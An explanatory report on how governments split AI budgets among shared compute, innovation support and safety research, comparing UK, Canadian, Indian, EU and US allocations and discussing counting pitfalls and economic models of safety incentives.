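# Dividing a National AI Budget Among Compute, Innovation and Safety Research

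## What a national AI budget pays for

A national AI budget is the public money a government spends on artificial intelligence over a year or a few years. Ministries, research funders and agencies usually each hold a part of it. Most of the money goes to shared computing power, help for companies that build or adopt AI, and research and testing that make AI systems safer. Whoever draws up the budget has to decide how to split it among these. A government that has never paid for safety work also needs to know what a small first safety budget can do. The people who then run a safety institute have to divide their effort among research, standards and work with other countries.

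### One purchase of each kind

Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. It becomes shared compute when the state pays for all or part of it and opens it to many users, such as university researchers, start-ups and public bodies. Compute is measured in accelerator-hours, and one accelerator-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. A research group that wins 10,000 accelerator-hours on a public supercomputer can run 100 chips for a little over four days.

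The government, by contrast, pays for the building and the chips first and hands out the hours later. A machine with 1,000 chips offers 24,000 accelerator-hours each day. If users run jobs for 18,000 of them, utilisation (the share of available hours that are used) is 75%, and the other 6,000 are lost. Britain has bought such a machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, and, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, has committed £2 billion to expand the country's compute twentyfold by 2030. Researchers and start-ups pay nothing for their hours under the offer described in Tech.eu's *UK government announces billions of pounds of AI investment* (2025).

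Innovation support is public money that helps firms build, sell or adopt AI. It comes as grants, loans, equity (the state buys shares), tax relief or advice. A typical example is a grant to a start-up whose software might shorten hospital waiting lists, one of the problems named in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The benefit to the state depends on additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the public money. If the start-up would have raised the same sum from private investors and hired the same engineers, the additionality is zero, however well the company does.

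Safety research is work to understand, measure and reduce the harm that AI systems can do. Much of it consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Here the government mostly pays for staff, such as a team that checks whether a new model can break into computer networks. Britain's AI Security Institute ran such tests on "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, and on closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The gap gives ministers an estimate of how long the country has to prepare after a company's closed model acquires a hacking skill before anyone can download a model that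 has it.

Some of this work produces a standard, an agreed written specification or procedure that is usually voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. Much of it has not yet led to an agreed procedure. The institute warned in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

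Budget headings do not always follow these definitions. In October 2026 the British government announced a set of AI measures. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counted £621 million in itemised funding, including £415 million for security. But only £120 million of the security money goes to the AI Security Institute. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the rest pays for a biosecurity programme, cyber defences that use AI, and a centre that will use AI tools to look for weak points in the country's infrastructure. These programmes mostly use AI as a means of protection, so counting the full £415 million as safety research would overstate the safety share more than threefold.

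The same package includes up to £200 million in model credits from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic for the new biosecurity laboratory. These credits are in-kind support, meaning goods or services instead of cash. The laboratory can use them to run the two companies' models but not to pay biologists' salaries, and the £200 million figure is presumably based on the companies' own prices.

### From promise to payment

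An innovation ministry, such as Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, usually designs the programmes and often runs the company funds. Research councils pay universities and laboratories. UK Research and Innovation, the umbrella body for Britain's councils, has earmarked £1.6 billion for AI from 2026 to 2030, its largest commitment ever to a single technology area, according to The London Weekly's *UK unveils ambitious AI strategy*. Standards bodies, such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develop measurement methods and technical specifications. State investors can also take part. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, announced in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* that the British Business Bank would put £150 million into a fund for AI hardware firms.

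National AI budgets also fund safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. Their official names vary, and most are part of a larger government body. The British institute is a directorate of the science ministry, the American one belongs to NIST, and Japan's is inside an agency for promoting information technology. Safety institutes therefore tend to get their money through the parent body's budget, which also has to cover other work.

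Ministers announce public funding, the legislature appropriates it (gives legal permission to spend it), and a public body then spends it. The British package was at the announcement stage when the Treasury published it on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. A Budget speech sets out plans, but departments can spend only what Parliament approves.

The United States has a further step. Congress can *authorise* a programme, which creates it in law and names a sum that later appropriations may provide, but releases no cash. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year for the American safety body. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal and conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much the body needed. Congress had meanwhile appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal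 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports all three figures, and any of them could be mistaken for the budget, but the body could spend only the appropriated money, which was at most $10 million.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* concerns other departments, but it shows the general American practice for spending public money. Each agency must stay within the sums that Congress appropriated, file an operating plan within 45 days of the law's enactment, and justify any later shift of money between programmes. The agency then still has to sign contracts, judge grant applications and hire staff. Comparing one country's announcements with another's actual spending will therefore make the first country's spending look larger than it is.

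### Why the three uses compete, and where they overlap

Compute, innovation and safety research compete for a limited total, and they also compete with spending unrelated to AI. NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, gets its money from the same US spending bill as the Justice Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation, a large funder of university research. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for all of them and identifies the coming census as needing substantial extra resources. AI funding can also rise while overall science funding falls. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research while its senior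 science adviser told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

The other limit is the supply of skilled people. Start-ups also want to hire the engineers who can keep a large cluster of chips running or build a convincing test of a model's hacking skills, and AI companies can usually pay them more than start-ups or publicly funded projects can. Staffing therefore limits absorptive capacity, the amount of money that a field or organization can use well in a year, given its people, projects and procedures.

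The early institutes suggest that a larger budget does not always mean faster hiring. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the Brussels think tank CFG, found that the American institute, which had $10 million, named the well-known researcher Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety 74 days after its leadership took office. The European Union's AI Office started with €46.5 million, several times as much, but still had no head for its safety unit more than a hundred days after its launch. The comparison is not quite fair, since the AI Office also has a law to enforce and had to fit into an existing bureaucracy, but money was plainly not what delayed the appointment.

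The three uses compete for money, but spending on one can also help another. Safety researchers need chips to run and probe the models they study, so a public supercomputer can serve them too. Obernolte made this case for the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme that began as a pilot in 2024. He told the committee that it would give researchers and students what they need to develop "safe and trustworthy AI", and that without such access advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. A public supercomputer helps safety only if safety researchers get hours on it, which a budget can specify.

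Compute and innovation support overlap even more. By the time of Reeves's speech, Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, a state body that backds domestic AI companies, had made three equity investments and helped six companies with compute. Free accelerator time for a start-up is a subsidy to that start-up, however the budget classifies it. Hardware purchases can also serve both purposes. Under a June 2026 plan reported by IFA Magazine, Britain will spend £400 million on new chips for its public AI supercomputer, including £150 million on chips for running models day to day. The government intends to act as an early customer for British chip designers. The same £400 million could therefore appear under compute in one table and under innovation support in another, and adding the tables together would count it twice.

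Governments also say that safety spending pays for itself through sales, because customers trust tested products. The Treasury expects its security package to give investors confidence and "help drive adoption". The AI Security Institute (2026) similarly argues that trust and adoption both depend on a shared understanding of why AI systems behave as they do. This is plausible, particularly for buyers such as hospitals and banks that answer for their suppliers' mistakes. But both bodies have programmes to defend, and their claims are expectations unsupported by sales figures. A budget should therefore treat any extra sales as a possible bonus.

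### Where safety institutes came from

The safety institutes are the newest bodies spending this money. Britain set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI risks. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the world's first government-backed AI safety body and the model for those that followed. The United States announced its own institute the same week as the summit and launched it within NIST in February 2024. Japan opened one early that year. Canada announced one in April 2024 with C$50 million, according to OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*; CFG says the money covers five years.

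Some governments gave the job to an organisation they already had. Singapore used a digital trust centre set up in 2022, and the European Union used its AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act. An international network of institutes was formed in 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

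In 2025 the British and American AI safety institutes and the international network of such institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. In the same release Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said that it had focused on security from the start. On 3 June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In December the network became the International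 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

By November 2026 the American body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its allocation was still $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Older documents shorten its 2025 name to CAISI, which is also the abbreviation of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so "the US centre" and "the Canadian institute" are safer terms. Tracing the money over several years is more reliable by office and parent department, since a search for "safety" will miss much of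 it.

### Public money beside private money

All these sums are small compared with what companies spend. The £621 million that Britain itemised in October 2026 is about $833 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In the same month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the combined 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion, about a thousand times the British package.

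The companies' figure covers buildings and equipment of every kind, not only AI chips, and the British figure leaves out programmes that ministers had announced earlier. Adding the £2 billion for compute and the £1.6 billion from UK Research and Innovation, and ignoring any double counting, brings the British total to roughly $5.7 billion. That is still under 1% of what the five companies plan to invest in 2026 alone, and Britain will spread its money over several years.

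*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts spending by four of those companies, all but SpaceX, at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the whole October package in about nine hours, and of the US centre's annual allocation in a little over six minutes. A government with a budget of this size cannot buy as many chips as the companies do, but it can decide who outside them gets access to some compute, which firms get help that investors would not have given, and whether anyone independent tests the models.

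## How governments have divided the money

In April 2024, shortly before the federal budget, Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced a C$2.4 billion package of AI measures. It is the easiest national AI budget to break down, because the government gave an amount for every measure and nearly all of them fit under compute, innovation support or safety research.

Of Canada's C$2.4 billion, compute got C$2 billion (83%), partly for a fund to help researchers and companies get computing time soon and partly to build infrastructure in Canada over a longer period. Firms got C$300 million (12.5%). Of this, C$200 million would go through regional development agencies to start-ups and to businesses adopting AI, and C$100 million through a National Research Council programme for small and medium-sized companies. The new Canadian AI Safety Institute and a retraining scheme for workers whose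 jobs AI may disrupt got C$50 million (2.1%) each.

The smallest item, C$5.1 million, was for the office of a commissioner who would enforce a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The Government of Canada had already left the commissioner out of the short list of AI investments it published for a consultation in June 2024. Counting this item means including money for a job that was never created, but the sum is too small to matter for the percentages.

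### Putting other budgets beside Canada's

Few governments announce their AI money this tidily, so comparing them requires deciding what to count. The table below counts public money that was new when ministers announced it, and leaves out company contributions, guarantees, loan schemes and private investment. The safety column includes only money for the national safety institute, except for India, where it shows the budget line for "safe and trusted AI". The percentages are shares of each row's total, so they don't depend on exchange rates.

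| Budget | Public money | Period | Compute | Innovation support | Safety research | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, April 2024 package | C$2.41bn | Five years for compute and the institute | 83% | 12.5% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Canada, June 2026 strategy | C$2.36bn | Not stated | 30% | 48% | 2.1% | 20% |
| Canada, both together | C$4.77bn | Mixed | 57% | 30% | 2.1% | 11% |
| UK, October 2026 package | £621m | Mostly not stated | 0% | 29% | 19% | 51% |
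| UK, October package plus earlier commitments | £3.36bn | Mixed | 60% | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| India, IndiaAI Mission (2024) | ₹10,372 crore | Five years | 44% | 25% | 0.2% | 30% |

The United States and the European Union have no row because neither has a single package that covers all three uses.

The "Period" column is the least satisfactory. According to the OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026), Canada committed C$2 billion for compute over five years from 2024–25, an average of C$400 million a year. The C$50 million for the institute also covers five years, so the two sums can be compared directly. Dividing a one-year safety budget by a five-year total would make the safety share look a fifth of its true size.

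Canada's older strategies show how much the length of a funding period can change a comparison. The first phase of its national AI strategy, launched in 2017, had C$125 million over five years. The second, launched in 2021, had C$443.8 million over ten. The total was about three and a half times as large, but the average yearly amount rose by less than 80%, from C$25 million to about C$44 million.

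When a government doesn't say how many years its funding covers, the shares still show what ministers chose to announce together, but any annual figure is guesswork. Britain's October package mixes a multi-year total with a yearly amount. EconoTimes lists £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute and £10 million per year for research into AI's effects on jobs and industry. The £621 million total leaves out the yearly item because its duration is unknown.

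### Old and new money in Canada

Canada's next large package was the strategy "AI for All", which Prime Minister Mark Carney announced in June 2026. Riehl (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, put the spending at C$2.3 billion. The ten sums attached to new commitments in Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) add up to C$2.36 billion:

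- C$700 million for the Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller companies pay for computing time
- C$500 million for regional agencies to promote AI adoption and commercialisation
- C$500 million for a growth fund that can buy stakes in Canadian AI firms
- C$130 million to turn research at the national AI institutes into companies
- C$400 million for health, half of it for a programme to improve patients' outcomes and half for two health-data projects
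- C$80 million for digital skills in schools and for creative artists
- C$50 million to expand the safety institute

Compute fell from 83% of the 2024 package to 30% of the new one, while innovation support rose from 12.5% to 48%. The shift mostly reflects earlier compute commitments rather than a change of priorities. The government still had more than C$2 billion of those commitments to deliver, and it said in the strategy that it would continue to deliver them. Compute makes up 57% of the two packages combined.

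The safety institute got C$50 million both times, which came to 2.1% each time because the packages were almost the same size. The government probably chose C$50 million as a round number that seemed about right for a small institute, not to keep the share constant. It also promised to renew the Standards Council's AI programme and to create a certificate for trustworthy AI products, but gave no sums for either, so the true figure for safety-related work is probably somewhat higher.

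The strategy also includes a good deal of money that was not new. It refers to C$1.75 billion for venture capital, C$1.7 billion for attracting skilled people, C$159 million for intellectual property and C$50 million for a job-matching service, all from the 2025 budget. It also includes a C$500 million lending programme at the state-owned Business Development Bank and the earlier compute money. Adding all of these to the new commitments gives a total of about C$8.5 billion, more than three and a half times the new money alone. The safety institute's share of that larger total drops to 0.6%, although its funding is unchanged.

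Top-ups cause a smaller version of the same mistake. The Compute Access Fund began with C$300 million from the 2024 compute money, so the new C$700 million brings it to C$1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*. Adding the full C$1 billion to the C$2 billion from 2024 counts the first C$300 million twice and gives C$3 billion instead of the correct C$2.7 billion.

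Public announcements sometimes don't show whether two budgets count the same money. Canada's 2025 budget contained C$925.6 million for public AI infrastructure (Unpublished, *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'*). In April 2026 the government invited applications to build a large public supercomputer, under a programme that both the 2024 and 2025 budgets support (Government of Canada, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026). Some of the C$925.6 million may therefore have already been counted in the 2024 budget.

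The table leaves out the C$925.6 million because it is unclear how much of it is new. Compute has 57% of the combined total and the institute 2.1% if none of it is new, compared with 64% and 1.8% if all of it is. The uncertainty matters for estimating how many chips Canada can buy, but it hardly affects the share for safety.

The C$700 million for compute access could also be classified as innovation support. The government put it in its chapter on growing Canadian companies, not the one on infrastructure, which is defensible because the money goes to small firms that want to bring products to market. Counted that way, innovation support would receive 78% of the 2026 strategy and compute would receive nothing. The table counts the money as compute because the firms can spend it only on computing time and because Canada classified the same fund as compute in 2024. Either choice is reasonable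 as long as the same rule applies to every row.

### Guarantees, loans and plans that never started

Canada's most recent budget, *Budget 2026*, presented on 5 November 2026, is harder to put in a table because its main AI commitment is in megawatts rather than dollars. The government promised to help Canadian AI companies access 500 megawatts of compute through "backstops and offtake agreements". Data-centre builders measure capacity by the power a site can draw. A backstop is a promise to cover a loss if a customer cannot pay, and an offtake agreement is a promise to buy a set amount of something before the plant that will produce it exists.

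Guarantees are used because lenders want large purchase commitments before they finance a data centre, and a start-up is a risky customer. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, called this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). The likely solution is for the government to pool the orders of many small companies and guarantee them. The 500-megawatt pledge is large compared with Canada's current AI data-centre capacity of about 300 megawatts.

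A guarantee may cost nothing or nearly its full value. Suppose a government guarantees C$100 million of computing capacity purchases by start-ups. If every start-up pays, the guarantee costs nothing. If firms with a fifth of the orders go bankrupt and nobody else wants their capacity, it costs C$20 million. If an AI slump bankrupts most of them at once, it could cost nearly the full C$100 million, probably in a year when the government is already short of money. The budget should show the maximum and expected losses separately from ordinary spending. Until somebody has estimated those losses, the guarantee should not be counted in the budget's percentage shares.

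A C$500 million lending programme whose borrowers repay most of the money with interest costs far less than C$500 million in grants. Equity is somewhere in between, because the state may get its money back with a profit, or lose it. The table lists the C$500 million growth fund at full value because the government has to find the cash now, but the fund could end up costing much less than the grants next to it.

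Very large financing promises also tend to be the least certain. In December 2024 the Canadian government committed C$15 billion in debt and equity for data centres, over six times the whole April package. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that the programme never launched, and the 2025 budget did not revive it. Any comparison from early 2025 that included the C$15 billion would have shown Canada spending about 98% of its AI money on compute and 0.3% on its safety institute, and neither figure would have been valid a year later.

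The remaining digital items in the November 2026 budget are only loosely about AI. Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, says the largest new digital spending is a C$1 billion fund for government IT projects, and notes that the government has given no details of what it will buy. The budget also has C$176.3 million over five years for a commission to enforce new laws on privacy and online harm. That is about C$35 million a year, more than three times the yearly amount the safety institute got in 2024.

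### Why Britain's security share looks so high

Britain's October 2026 package gives security programmes £415 million of its £621 million, or 67%. Britain gives safety a larger share than Canada, which gives it 2.1%, but the gap is far smaller than the roughly 32-fold difference between those percentages.

HM Treasury divided the security money into £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £70 million for the centre that will look for weak points in infrastructure and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". Only the institute does safety research, so on the narrow definition the safety share is £120 million out of £621 million, or 19%. The Cyber Shield money includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity firms, which is innovation support rather than protection.

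A government that counts vaccine funding as AI safety research could believe its research programme is much larger than it is. There is a reasonable case for the wider definition, because if AI makes it easier to break into a power station or design a virus, better security and faster vaccines reduce the harm it can do. An extra million might well save more lives if spent on vaccines than on model tests. But vaccines would be useful without any AI threat, and funding them doesn't help anyone find out whether the next model is dangerous.

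The planned AI Biosecurity Lab is a borderline case. It will work on biological risks "including those enabled by advances in AI", according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), but its first projects are for detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines and treatments. Adding its £100 million of public money to the institute's £120 million gives a share of 35%. The same package can therefore have a safety share of 19%, 35% or 67%, depending on which programmes count as safety research. It is probably best to give protective programmes their own category, such as "resilience", which readers can add to safety research if they want to.

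Canada's share also rises under a wider definition, though by less. Counting the new privacy and online-harms commission as AI safety would raise the combined Canadian share from 2.1% to 5.6%. The commission's job is so broad that few people would accept this, but it is no stranger than counting disease surveillance in Britain.

The shares depend just as much on what spending the total includes. The October list has no shared compute because the government had already committed £2 billion to it. A package that adds to earlier commitments shows only what ministers thought was missing, which in October 2026 was evidently security. The British figure and Canada's 83% for compute are both extreme because each describes a single announcement rather than all of the government's AI spending.

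Britain had also made earlier safety commitments, so adding only the earlier compute money would overstate compute's share. Rachel Reeves had pledged £240 million for the AI Security Institute, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and the Treasury described the October sum as "additional". The Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, had £500 million before October, according to the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, and then received another £60 million.

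With these included, the sum is:

£2,000m compute + £500m Sovereign AI Fund + £240m institute + £621m October package = £3,361m

The institute's share is £360 million (£240 million plus £120 million), or 10.7% of the total. Compute's share is 60%, close to the 57% in Canada's combined figures.

This calculation is rough. The commitments cover different years, and some compute may be counted twice because the Sovereign AI Fund provides it to companies as part of its support. The calculation also excludes the £1.6 billion that UK Research and Innovation has earmarked for AI. Including it would lower the safety share to about 7%, but excluding it makes the comparison with Canada fairer, because Canada's two packages leave out its research councils' ordinary grants. Those councils have awarded C$936.8 million for AI research since 2017–18.

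Britain's safety share is therefore about five times Canada's, rather than 32 times as in the first comparison. The difference is still large under every reasonable definition.

The £500 million fund also appeared in an announcement about "AI and quantum" that included £2 billion for quantum technology. Only a fifth of the combined £2.5 billion counts as AI spending, because quantum computing is a different technology.

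### Company credits in public totals

The Cabinet Office advertised the Biosecurity Lab's funding as "up to £300mn", a figure that combines £100 million of public money with support from companies. OpenAI has promised £100 million in compute and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

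Counting the credits as part of the October package would raise its total to £821 million. Biosecurity's share would rise from 27% to 44%, and the AI Security Institute's would fall from 19% to 15%, even though the government's own choices had not changed. That is reason enough to leave in-kind support out of any table meant to show how a government divided its money.

The credits should still appear somewhere, because the lab can do more with them. Their value to the lab depends on how much it would have spent on model use without them. Suppose it had planned to spend £15 million on running commercial models. The credits save it that £15 million, which it can now use for salaries or equipment. The other £185 million in credits covers extra model use that the lab would not have paid for. Some of this may be very valuable, for instance if it lets scientists screen thousands of possible drugs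 instead of hundreds. But it is worth less to the lab than £185 million in cash, or the lab would have spent cash on it.

The credits also probably cost the companies less than their stated value, since list prices include a profit margin. "Up to" means the final figure could be smaller. A careful budget would list the cash first, with a note beside it giving the credits' supplier, stated value, permitted uses and expiry date. Planners should also check that there is enough cash to use the credits, because a lab with twice as much in credits as in public money could easily run out of cash to pay biologists before it uses up its model time.

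Private investment can inflate public totals in the same way. Canada's 2026 strategy described partnerships that might provide 850 megawatts of compute by 2030, with investment "in the tens of billions". Companies would presumably supply nearly all of that money. If it were counted as public spending, every other item in the strategy would look negligible.

### India, the European Union and the United States

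India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this was about $1.25 billion at the time. The official breakdown was ₹4,563 crore for compute, ₹1,943 crore for start-up finance and ₹689 crore for application development. Most of the rest was for home-grown models, skills and data.

"Safe and trusted AI" got about ₹20 crore (roughly $2.5 million), or 0.2% of the total. Salaries are lower in India than in Canada or Britain, so the same money pays for more work, but not enough to close a gap of this size. The safety allocation would have to be ten times as large to reach Canada's share. These figures are the original allocations, and India may divide its actual spending differently.

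India spread its money much more evenly than Canada did in its 2024 package, giving less than half to compute and a quarter to firms. India could evidently fund a serious compute programme and several other large programmes in one budget, so its tiny safety allocation was a choice that compute costs alone cannot explain.

The usable figures for the European Union are older and hard to compare. The Canadian government's June 2024 consultation paper put the budget of EuroHPC, the European programme for shared supercomputers, at €7.0 billion. The AI Office's initial €46.5 million is 0.7% of that. This ratio is nearly meaningless because EuroHPC's machines also run climate models and physics simulations, and the AI Office is also a regulator. The two figures therefore overstate spending on AI compute and on safety research, and nobody can tell from the totals which error is larger.

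European budgets can also lead to double counting, because the EU and national governments fund some projects together. France was paying $283 million towards the $584 million Jules Verne supercomputer, with EuroHPC and the Netherlands contributing to the rest. A table that listed $584 million for France and €7.0 billion for the EU would count EuroHPC's contribution twice. Each row should include only that government's own contribution.

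The same Canadian paper listed £900 million of British compute, including a very large machine in Edinburgh that a new government shelved a few weeks later. Such comparisons go out of date quickly, and governments that want more money for compute have a reason to quote their rivals' largest announcements.

In the United States, AI funding is spread across agencies. The closest figure to a national total is the $5 billion the White House pledged in July 2026 for AI in government-backed research. The US centre's $10 million a year would be 0.2% of that pledge, the same as India's share, but this compares a one-year appropriation with a pledge. The National Science Foundation has also funded safety research at universities, so the centre's budget is only part of American public spending on safety.

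Comparing the institutes' budgets is safer, provided the periods match. The Canadian institute started with a smaller annual budget than the American one, despite its larger total. Its original C$50 million was spread over five years, and the resulting C$10 million a year is worth less than the American institute's US$10 million.

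## How to compare compute, innovation support and safety research

Other countries' budget shares are a poor guide to how a government should divide its own AI budget. Canada's 2.1% for safety, for example, probably results from choosing a round sum. A government would do better to ask whether each use needs public money at all, and then what the next million pounds would achieve in each.

### Where private money falls short

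The state has a reason to fund AI when the people who decide how much to spend on it get too little of the benefit or bear too little of the harm. Usefulness alone is not a reason, because customers and investors pay for most useful things.

The usual reason to support innovation is spillovers, the benefits of a firm's research that go to people who didn't pay for it. Suppose a start-up could spend £1 million on a better way to read medical scans, worth £3 million to the country. If rivals would soon copy the method and leave the start-up with £800,000, it won't do the work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that economists find spillovers more often for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for other assets. Spillovers are a good reason to fund firms' research but a much weaker reason to fund their marketing, because a firm keeps most of the gains from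 marketing.

The market failure in compute is that some good projects can't raise the money to pay for it. University researchers publish their results, so they have no revenue to repay a loan, and a small firm may have no collateral that a lender would accept. A high price alone is not a market failure, since chips are scarce. Subsidizing a large company that could rent the same chips anyway just gives it a discount.

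*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows how such a discount can still reach the public. A subsidy lowers the costs of a company that supplies AI models, the company charges other firms less to adapt those models, and consumers gain. That gain may or may not exceed the cost of the subsidy. The Chinese city of Shenzhen has a 500 million yuan annual programme that covers up to half of firms' compute costs. If a firm would have bought 10 million yuan of compute anyway, and buys 12 million yuan's worth because the city covers half, the city pays 6 million yuan for 2 million yuan of extra compute.

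Safety research also has spillovers, and it concerns harm to people outside the transaction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images, for example, the harm falls on the victims rather than on the user or the developer. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival.

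*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the spillover argument to AI tests. A private producer of tests gets only a fraction of what valid tests are worth to society, so it invests too little in keeping them valid. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the producer gets only a fraction, and that fraction could be 10% or 90%. The argument supports some public funding for tests but doesn't show how much.

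### Which safety work companies leave undone

Companies already pay for a lot of safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. An agency loses money when its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a trip. The supplier first decides how much safety training to pay for. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, and the agencies choose how much training to add before they compete for customers.

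The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The supplier may spend too little, because its training helps every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees.

Tsoy's results on subsidies matter most for a budget. As long as the agencies pay for some training, a small subsidy to the supplier does not make the chatbots safer, because the agencies cut their own spending to match, whereas a subsidy to the agencies raises safety. If the supplier already does all the training, the subsidy has to go to the supplier. Fines and compulsory minimum standards also raise safety and need much less public money, but they reduce profits, and very strict standards could drive the supplier out of the market.

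Tsoy assumes identical firms, a single supplier and perfect enforcement. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, so the results apply to everyday faults. Trout argues that competition deals with many of these faults, since customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, but gives companies little reason to prepare for rare disasters. Companies are also likely to do too little exploratory safety research, because the costs come early and rivals can use the results. Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance, but also calls public research grants "essential", even though they don't benefit insurers.

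*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the risk of catastrophe when three AI companies race to build systems that surpass human scientists. Each company considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and wins more business by arriving earlier. In the main example, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on their research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If they kept racing but devoted 25% of their compute to safety, up from 5%, the chance would fall only to 53.6%.

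Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations. The weak effect of safety spending also depends on Gan's assumption that five times as much safety compute produces only about 1.6 times as much learning. If safety research responds better to money than that, the gap between the two policies shrinks. The model still gives a reason to doubt that subsidies for companies' safety work can replace limits on speed, because a subsidised company gains just as much from hurrying.

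*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of companies left to themselves. It describes two firms that would permanently lose their profits in a disaster. Under some conditions, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what current safety measures can handle, then pauses until those measures or its rival catches up. Safety advances at a fixed rate that the firms don't control. If public research raised that rate, the firms might develop faster at the same level of danger, so part of the benefit would be earlier products.

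Public funding for safety research should therefore go mainly to work on rare and severe harms, and to tests whose results everyone can use. Faults that customers complain about need public funding least. Deciding how much to spend in total is harder, and none of these models gives a figure for a national budget.

### The next pound in each use

The basic rule for dividing a budget is to move money until the last pound in each use does the same amount of good:

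MB(compute) = MB(innovation support) = MB(safety research)

Marginal benefit (MB) is the extra benefit to society from the last pound spent. If the last pound yields £3 in safety research and £2 in compute, moving a pound from compute to safety gains £1. A sensible funder pays for the best projects first, so as more money moves, each newly funded safety project yields less and each compute project cut would have yielded more, until the gain disappears.

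The table gives invented benefits, in millions of pounds, for a government with £60 million to spend in blocks of £10 million.

| Block | Compute | Innovation support | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First £10m | 30 | 22 | 40 |
| Second £10m | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| Third £10m | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| Fourth £10m | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Fifth £10m | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Sixth £10m | 9 | 5 | 2 |

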